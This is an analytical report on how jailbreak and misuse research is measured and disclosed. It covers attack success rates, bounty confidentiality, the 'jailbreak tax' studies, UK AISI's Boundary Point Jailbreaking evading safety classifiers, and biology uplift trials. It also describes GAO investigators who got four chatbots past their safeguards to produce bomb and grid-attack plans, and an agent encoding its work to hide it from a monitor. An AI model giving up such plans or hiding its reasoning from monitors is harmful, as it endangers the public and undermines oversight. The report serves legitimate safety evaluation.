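Vague descriptions are a more avoidable problem. Cisco and its academic partners started with 50 plain harmful requests and used an algorithm to produce the jailbreaks, but Fortune (2025) wrote that they had "bombarded" DeepSeek R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts. A reader who followed Fortune's description would run a different test. The model's name can be ambiguous too. *Illusory Safety* used the full R1 only in its jailbreak tests. Its further-training experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, so it would be inaccurate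 to summarize them as showing that "further training removes DeepSeek R1's safeguards".

Testers also need to define their scores. An "up to 99.4%" success rate is the highest of several figures, so anyone repeating the test must know what varied between them. They also need to know whether the tester kept the best of several answers. The Frontier Model Forum attributes much of the difficulty of comparing different assessors' results to a lack of technical standards.

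FAR.AI's findings on DeepSeek and Kimi are easier to check than most. The weights of both are public, so an outsider can keep a copy that won't change. The DeepSeek jailbreak was already public. The outsider would still need a set of harmful requests, but with success rates so close to 100%, any reasonable set should give a high figure. If a second team got 60%, readers would know that one of the tests was flawed. However, FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek through the company's official API, so a downloaded copy might behave slightly differently.

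Results for closed models with strong safeguards are much harder to check. The developer can change the model at any time, the attacks that work are rare and usually secret, and a small difference in method may determine whether a tester finds one. Outside verification is therefore weakest for the models that governments and customers rely on most.

### Confidentiality and grading

The terms testers agree to also affect what the public learns from these tests. The confidentiality agreements for bounties on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They add that it may be unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is free to warn the other companies.

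Anthropic has a much more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after the US government intervened over the model's cyber abilities. Another, better reason may be that a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed, but there is no equivalent repair for a leaked weapon recipe. That is a good argument for never publishing the model's answers, but a weaker one for hiding the fact that someone found a jailbreak and the developer has since fixed it.

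Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers' unpublished rules for grading reports differ so much that one company's most serious category might barely interest another. They argue that companies have a motive to give reports lower severity grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. One developer's count of "severe" jailbreaks therefore can't be compared with another's, and neither count is an independent finding.

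Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this argument. Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers, and he complains that the developers dispute its severity ratings. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are partly guessing at developers' motives. The confidentiality terms they quote are much firmer evidence, because the companies wrote them.

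SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. Researchers who break these companies' models are therefore not bound to confidentiality by a bounty agreement, and may post their findings on social media if the company doesn't respond. As a result, the number of published jailbreaks could be higher for a company with no reporting channel than for one with a strict confidentiality agreement, even if their models are equally easy to break.

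### Testers' incentives

Some testers take money from the companies they assess. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs and has published rules to limit the conflict of interest. It discloses whether it received funding, refuses payment that depends on the results, and allows no developer to control its work. It also discloses which configurations it could use and states publicly if its access was too limited.

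These rules deal well with direct bribery but less well with dependence on access. A group that needs early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it. SecureBio's publication of the 2.1% figure is some evidence that it can resist this pressure. But the figure appeared on 2 December, after OpenAI had fixed the problem and released the model, so it harmed OpenAI less than a report of an unrepaired flaw would have. The way testers report a serious flaw that a developer declines to fix would be better evidence.

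Security companies have the opposite incentive, because a frightening result can bring in customers. SplxAI concluded from its own tests that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was "not yet ready for safe deployment" and, a few lines later, invited readers to buy a test of their own model. Cisco also sells AI security products. Non-profits have a similar incentive, since they raise money by showing that a problem needs solving. FAR.AI described breaking GPT-5 in the same article where it announced more than $30 million in new funding.

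The findings can be accurate despite these incentives. Cisco's result for DeepSeek R1 looks more credible now that FAR.AI, which doesn't sell Cisco's products, has found similar weaknesses in a later DeepSeek model. The incentives have more influence on which models people test, which results they publish and how they word the headline than on whether the findings are accurate.

Publication alone can create a misleading picture. Suppose 20 teams attack a model and each has a 10% chance of breaking it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

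1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If only successful teams publish, readers will probably hear that the model is broken and won't hear about the 18 or so teams that failed. The report of a flaw is still correct, but readers will overestimate how easily a typical team could find one.

Confidentiality agreements create the opposite bias in the public record, because they keep bounty hunters from publishing their successful jailbreaks. Published independent research tends to make models look easier to break than they are, while developers' announcements tend to make them look harder to break. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

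Some testers publish results in which safeguards held. FAR.AI included two such models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and SecureBio's public charts include many models whose scores hardly changed. Both groups chose the models and tests in advance and reported all results together, which leaves much less room for selective publication.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders can see and publish. If a researcher posts a working jailbreak before the company fixes it, attackers can use it immediately. The Frontier Model Forum says that detailed documents about safeguards could also help people defeat them, and that repeating some tests would require trade secrets or infrastructure that a company can't share securely.

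Giving testers deeper access also creates risks. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, list seven, including theft of the model, manipulation of it, stolen login details and access that continues after the test. A tester who holds the weights of a frontier model is a tempting target for a foreign intelligence service, and a small non-profit may have weaker security than the developer. The researchers drew mainly on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project and some participants worked for frontier developers, so developers' concerns were well represented, but their concern about theft is reasonable regardless of who funded the study.

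Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary, but disagree with the developers about how long it should last and what it should cover. Under their proposal, researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but could describe a finding in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected companies without waiting for permission. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this model, because it was specific enough for readers to understand what had gone wrong without showing them how to exploit it.

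### A clearing house and shared access tiers

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round, verify submitters' identities, and grade every finding by the same rubric, with specialists examining the model's answers. It would then alert all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, the researcher could publish the finding and collect a bounty funded jointly by the developers.

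The idea comes from cybersecurity. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has passed reports of software flaws to the companies affected and coordinated when the details become public. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and relies on developers choosing to respond.

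Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws in ways that could make this harder. A programmer can often fix a software bug with a small change and confirm that it is gone. Google has argued that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. OpenAI's quick repair of GPT-6.2 Astra gives their claim some support. However, the repair addressed a failure to refuse rather than a jailbreak, and nobody has shown how general it was. A clearing house would also hold a collection of the most dangerous working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

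Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. This would remove much of the developers' control over the record. But a count of successes would still be hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into finding them, since popular models attract more attackers. The statistics would be more useful if the clearing house also registered searches before they began, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that the record included searches that found nothing.

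Hurel and colleagues map six kinds of access, from sending queries to inspecting training data and computing infrastructure, against the security risks each creates. They match those risks with controls such as time limits and minimum necessary permissions. They want the industry to agree on common access tiers, which would mainly help developers and testers negotiate. Readers would also benefit. If a tester could report using a standard tier with named safeguards switched on, readers would be much less likely to mistake a result from a model without safeguards for one about the public product. The work covers only closed models, where the developer can still decide who gets which kind of access.

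Neither scheme suits open-weight models well. An embargo gives a developer time to repair a flaw, but the repair won't reach copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI therefore tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares the unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Sharing them may help some attackers who use a hosted version of the model, but attackers with their own copy gain little because they could already remove the safeguards.

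## Whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing and still leave it unable to answer well. Jailbreak prompts are often long and confusing, which may cause the model to make more mistakes on the question itself. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. If it occurs, an attack success rate would overstate the danger, and developers could cite a large tax as a reason to worry less about the jailbreaks that testers find.

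While building the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), they tested jailbreaks on forbidden requests with a model that answers such requests anyway, and on harmless requests with an ordinary model. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so worse answers had to mean a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that made a model with safeguards more willing to answer tended to make these two models' answers worse.

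### Harmless questions with known answers

It is hard to measure directly how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability to answer dangerous requests. Few people can tell whether a set of weapon instructions would work. Even an expert who finds them poor can't tell whether the jailbreak made them poor or the original model couldn't have done better. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse maths and biology questions with known answers. They could then mark the answers automatically and compare each jailbroken model with the original.

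The team gave some models a standing instruction not to discuss the topic and trained others further to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safeguards and reworded school maths problems, so a question about adding apples might become one about adding bombs. Odd wording alone might confuse a model, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and similar subjects. They kept a bomb question only if Claude could solve the unicorn version.

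They define the tax as

tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Leaving refusals out of J separates the quality of the answers from how often the attack works. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging attack had a tax of about 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken model's answers were right.

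Across eight attacks and five benchmarks, the jailbreak tax, or the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The attacks with the largest losses used a second AI model to keep rewriting the prompt, which can distort the question, although the researchers tried telling that model not to change it. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training can't have caused the losses.

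The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to how often an attack worked. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Another attack reduced Llama's accuracy in biology only slightly but worked on fewer than 20% of the questions.

The chance that an attacker gets a correct answer is the bypass rate multiplied by J, the model's accuracy once the bypass succeeds. Suppose attack A gets past 95% of refusals but the model then answers correctly only 10% of the time, while attack B gets past 20% and the model then answers correctly 75% of the time. Attack A yields correct answers to 9.5% of questions and attack B to 15%, despite A's much higher attack success rate. B would also suit a beginner better, because refusals are easier to spot than wrong answers.

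Anthropic found similarly uneven losses when it tested two attacks that could evade an earlier version of its classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. They did not find these losses reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could develop jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

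### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on newer models

Anthropic researchers tested this more broadly in May 2026. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them encode text in some way. The questions were multiple-choice and mainly about biology. These are the results for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting:

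| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
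| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The absolute loss is the drop in a model's accuracy in percentage points, and the relative loss is that drop as a share of its original accuracy. The average relative loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6, and the average absolute loss fell from 20.4 points to 7.1.

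Neither figure measures how capable the jailbroken model is. When Opus 4.6 used maximum thinking instead of its normal setting, its plain score on CloningScenarios rose from 75.8% to 97.0%, and its jailbroken score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25%, although an attacker would have been better off with maximum thinking. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking also outscored the older Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks, so an attacker would have done better on these questions with the newer model despite the loss from jailbreaking.

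CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. The plain scores on that benchmark are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions, and a score of 97.0% means one mistake. A few lucky answers could have changed the average noticeably.

### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, when jailbroken, the larger ones lost about as much of their ability as the smallest. But Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost less of their ability under almost every jailbreak.

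The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Many of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study make the model decode a message before it can answer, and stronger models are better at decoding. The team read transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy closely followed success at decoding. All 28 jailbreaks use fixed templates, so the study left out the attacks that use a second AI model, which had done the most damage in 2025. If such an attack loses or distorts part of the question, a stronger model may not be able to recover it.

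Comparing 92% with 7.7% exaggerates the change, because the 92% was the worst result for any attack in the earlier study, while the 7.7% is an average over many attacks on one model. Some attacks caused almost no loss of ability even in 2025.

The studies also differ in whether they used questions the models would normally refuse. Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions that Claude would have answered without a jailbreak, so they measured only how much the jailbreak's extra text reduced performance. The loss could be larger on a dangerous question, because a model might comply without full effort, as an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did when it replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that their results carry over to harmful requests.

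### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark needs reasoning by comparing the models' accuracy when answering immediately and when reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

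The models may have less capacity left for reasoning when they also have to deal with a complicated jailbreak, but the team did not test this explanation. Five benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between them. For example, the large loss on CloningScenarios may be due partly to length, since the median jailbreak there added nearly 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), at least seven times as many as on any other benchmark. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in the tax as maths problems got harder.

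Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version so that refusals could not affect the scores. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. The same model had lost only 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

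The 40% figure is a rough guide to how much of the model's ability an attacker would lose. For five of the jailbreaks, the agent was supposed to encode its work so that a monitor couldn't read it, but on average it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. A real monitor would probably have caught the unencoded turns. The team had also adapted the jailbreaks from ones meant for single questions, and a skilled attacker might find adaptations that weaken the model less.

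Even a small loss per answer can matter in a long project. On GPQA Diamond, jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy from 92.4% to 87.3%. If a project needed 20 answers of that difficulty, all of them correct, and mistakes were independent, the chance of success would fall from

0.924^20 ≈ 21% to 0.873^20 ≈ 7%.

A 5.5% relative loss on each question would compound to a 68% loss on the whole project. An attacker who can check answers and ask again would lose less, but checking may require the expertise they wanted from the model.

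### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the ones an attacker could use. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that those classifiers protect. Some complex encodings evaded the classifiers on 52% to 92% of the requests, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated technique, evaded them on 92% to 100% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the average loss was about 2%. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any more than the others.

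UK AISI had already tested the technique on real questions about biological misuse, using a rubric to check whether each answer contained specific technical details. The average score was 25.5% against Anthropic's classifiers, and it rose to 68% when the testers added basic prompting to draw out better answers. The average score against GPT-5's input classifier was 75.6%.

These scores show how much ability a model loses when jailbroken only if we also know the score of an unguarded model. A score of 68% would be a loss of about a third if the unguarded model scored 100%, but only 3% if it scored 70%. The rise from 25.5% to 68% still shows that a tester who stops at the first working jailbreak could badly underestimate what the model will provide.

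Few attackers could have done this. Each attack cost only a few hundred dollars to run, but took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it had spent months developing the technique. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Both developers have since added defences against it.

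### Whether a safety case can count on the tax

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. They add that risk assessments shouldn't discount the help a jailbroken model gives unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

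The best argument against a general claim that jailbroken models are much less capable is that attackers can choose their jailbreak. A single jailbreak that works and reduces accuracy only slightly is enough to refute the claim, however damaging the other 27 are. This conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic because it removes a possible argument for the safety of its models.

Most of the study's limitations suggest that jailbreaking reduces a model's abilities more than the study measured. Its questions were harmless, so the results don't include any loss from models holding back on harmful requests. The multiple-choice format gave the model the right answer as one of the options, which an attacker who doesn't know the answer can't do. It also hides part of the loss, because a model can get some questions right by guessing. Haiku 4.5's score on WMDP Bio fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative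 loss of 33%. Guessing among four options would average 25%, so the model lost 47% of its advantage over guessing.

For each jailbreak, the researchers also tried ten prompting strategies and reported results for the best one, which they needed the answers to identify. They did the same for the plain model, so the comparison is fair. A real attacker has no answer key for dangerous questions but could choose a strategy by testing several on harmless ones, much as the researchers did. It is harder to tell how much the restriction to one model family matters, and other companies' models may behave differently.

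These limits make 2% a poor estimate of how much of the model's ability an attacker would lose on a real weapons project, but they aren't evidence of a large loss that a developer could rely on. The recommendation is therefore reasonable. A developer that had measured the losses on realistic tasks might still argue that people without much skill can only use jailbreaks that do more damage to the model's abilities, but that argument would no longer hold once someone published a better jailbreak.

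A model with a small jailbreak tax can still give poor answers. Opus 4.6 got a third of the ProtocolQA questions wrong with or without a jailbreak. The tax also doesn't show whether an attacker needed the model.

### Questions too hard for a weak model

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a test in which a correct answer is evidence of real help from a strong model. The test is named after defences that track a user's behaviour across conversations. A question qualifies only if a weak model without safeguards can't answer it, strong models with safety training refuse it, and strong models that don't refuse can answer it.

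The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing biosecurity questions to make them harder and more clearly harmful, then filtered the results. About 1% of the candidates survived, leaving 50 biology questions. The researchers define uplift as

uplift = r_attack − r_weak,

where r_attack is the share of questions that the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right alone. Unlike J in the jailbreak tax, r_attack counts a refusal as a failure, so it combines getting past the safeguard with getting a correct answer.

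The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing. On GPT-5, the best conventional jailbreak got 18.7% of the questions right, which is worse than guessing among four options. An attacker who split the task into innocent-looking parts and used the weak model to combine the answers got 50.6%. Splitting helped because GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered about half of the parts. It lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model would answer directly.

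There are only 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The team accepted an answer if several strong models agreed on it, without an expert setting the answers, so a mistake the models all shared would have become part of the answer key. Some evidence suggests that the questions measure real ability. Across ten models, scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a combined measure of performance on biology benchmarks. The correlation was only 0.11 for the biology questions in WMDP, which both studies of the jailbreak tax used.

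Uplift also depends on the choice of weak model. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for the non-experts studied in human trials. But an attacker can download a much better model than Qwen2.5-7B. In the researchers' tests, the larger open-weight model Qwen3-235B got 73% of the questions right both alone and with GPT-5's help, so GPT-5 gave it no uplift. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's help, it got 85%. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, so the test needs harder questions to keep measuring what an attacker gains by jailbreaking a closed model.

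## Whether the answers help people cause harm

Brown and colleagues measured uplift by pairing a strong model with a weak one. Researchers can also measure it in people by giving only some of them a model and comparing the two groups' results.

### The choice of baseline

For one person attempting one harmful act, let *p*₀ be the chance of success with every other tool they have, and *p*₁ the chance if they can also use the model. The uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If N people make the attempt and a success does damage H on average, the model adds roughly

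N × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × H

to the expected harm. Risk therefore depends on uplift, however alarming or harmless an answer looks. A jailbreak score bears only on *p*₁, because a model that refuses everything leaves *p*₁ equal to *p*₀. The formula leaves out some effects, since a helpful model might also tempt more people to try or make a successful attack bigger.

Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, which can mislead on its own. Doubling a 10% chance of success adds 1,000 successes per 10,000 attempts, but doubling a 0.01% chance adds one.

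The baseline depends on what the person would use instead. Suppose a novice would succeed at some task 5% of the time with a search engine and textbooks, 12% of the time if they also had a free open-weight model, and 15% of the time with a jailbroken frontier model. In this invented example, AI as a whole adds ten percentage points, but the jailbreak adds only three. A government assessing the risk from AI would want the first number, and a developer assessing one jailbreak would want the second. Better open-weight models reduce the uplift from any one jailbreak while increasing the overall danger, so a small uplift doesn't necessarily mean the overall danger is low.

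### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of AI help with practical biology. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the then-current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

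For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

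| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

AI made no visible difference to the main result. It seems to have helped with cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates there was just short of statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and even if AI had no effect, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold.

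Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group than of the other group reached 21 of them. But these 22 comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

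The models ran without safety classifiers, and the harmless tasks were unlikely to trigger refusals. The trial therefore approximates the help a novice could have got from a successful jailbreak in mid-2025. If anything, it overstates that help, because participants avoided the loss of answer quality that jailbreaks can cause (the "jailbreak tax") and could consult three companies' models at once.

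### What the trial could have missed

When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little power to detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have detected this only 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. The result is strong evidence against the jump to 40% that the team had planned for, but only weak evidence against a moderate improvement.

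The participants may also have got less from the models than a determined person would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so extra use alone probably wouldn't have changed much.

The trial was harder than a real attempt in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't study at home and had only eight weeks, while a real attacker could take longer. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which participants never had to combine into a complete project. A real attacker would have to do all of this without being caught, and the trial didn't measure whether AI would help with this.

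The largest gap is between the models of mid-2025 and those of late 2026. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and every other model was older or arrived even later. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 97% on the CloningScenarios questions, and 73% when Zhu and colleagues jailbroke it. Those scores suggest that one of the obstacles in the trial has shrunk, though they don't prove that novices would now succeed in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

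Developers will probably always have released newer models by the time a laboratory trial is published. This one appeared in February 2026, six months after its last session, and developers release new models more often than every six months.

### Biology on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much larger gains. It tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, each with or without AI. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

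Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. The gain varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
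| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The last row illustrates how much the baseline matters. AI didn't measurably help participants, and the researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based. The evidence is imperfect, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

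Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. This comparison may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the researchers call ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. Novices would often have done better to copy the model's answer than to try to improve on it. They also had trouble telling which answers were right. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45%, and in a real project such overconfidence could delay someone by months.

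### Whether safeguards got in the way

The computer study, unlike the laboratory trial, also provides evidence about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers used AI annotators to look for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so a person who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. Many of the questions also came from academic tests, and models are unlikely to refuse those. An attacker making openly dangerous requests might meet many more refusals.

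The percentages are also hard to interpret. The same figures report that 83.1% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, but the study had only 57 participants, and no group of that size or smaller can produce that percentage. The figures probably count some people more than once. The finding is still useful in a limited way, because it shows that novices can get a lot of help with biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses without a jailbreak, and jailbreak scores don't measure that help.

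### Why the two results differ

The two studies used roughly the same models, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks. On a computer, a model can produce the finished answer, and the person only has to submit it. Laboratory work requires the person to keep cells alive and free of contamination, which takes manual skill and practice at spotting problems. This may be why participants valued videos so highly.

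The studies also measured success differently. A question set gives credit for each correct answer, while the trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks. If AI helps someone with the first task but not the third, they make progress but still fail on that measure, which is close to what happened in the trial.

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the computer study's results are compatible with AI making people 2.4 to 5.3 times as accurate. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate allows for a ratio of up to 2.62. The ranges overlap slightly, though the tasks are so different that the results needn't agree.

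For biological weapons, the laboratory result is more relevant to whether a novice could finish the work, and the computer result is more relevant to whether a novice could plan and troubleshoot it. A model's high score on biology questions, with or without a jailbreak, is therefore poor evidence that a novice could carry out the work. The gap between answering questions well and enabling harm should be much smaller when the harmful product is text or software.

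### Four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether chatbots would help with cruder attacks. In spring 2026 its investigators secretly questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account. The investigators got around the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

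Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in more detail in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full GAO report. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts from published research. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised based on each chatbot's replies. They would stop once they had potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

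GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most jailbreak testers check answers. Investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from the electricity industry, visited suggested locations and looked into whether a person could buy the materials. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect. But nobody built or attacked anything, and GAO couldn't verify every step. According to Brinsa, GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. This is a weaker claim than saying an attack would succeed. The plans also contained mistakes, such as targeting a convention centre on a day when it had no event.

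The investigators ran one test on each of four platforms. The tests show convincingly that such attempts can succeed, but they are much less informative about how often. Treating them as a random sample of similar attempts by similar people gives a 95% lower bound of only about 40% on the success rate, using the same calculation as for Cisco's 50 successes out of 50. For any single platform, one success out of one gives a lower bound of 2.5%. The tests can't be used to rank the companies, and GAO didn't publish which platform produced which plan. All four companies say they have improved their products since.

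The tests don't measure uplift either. GAO states that the information "wasn't new", and that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. But all four tests used a chatbot, with no comparison group to show how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. The chatbots may well have saved time, but how much that adds to the risk depends on whether planning holds such attackers back, or whether they more often fail because they can't get materials or because the police find them first. The investigators also played novices, and a professional investigator may be much better than a real novice at improvising after a refusal.

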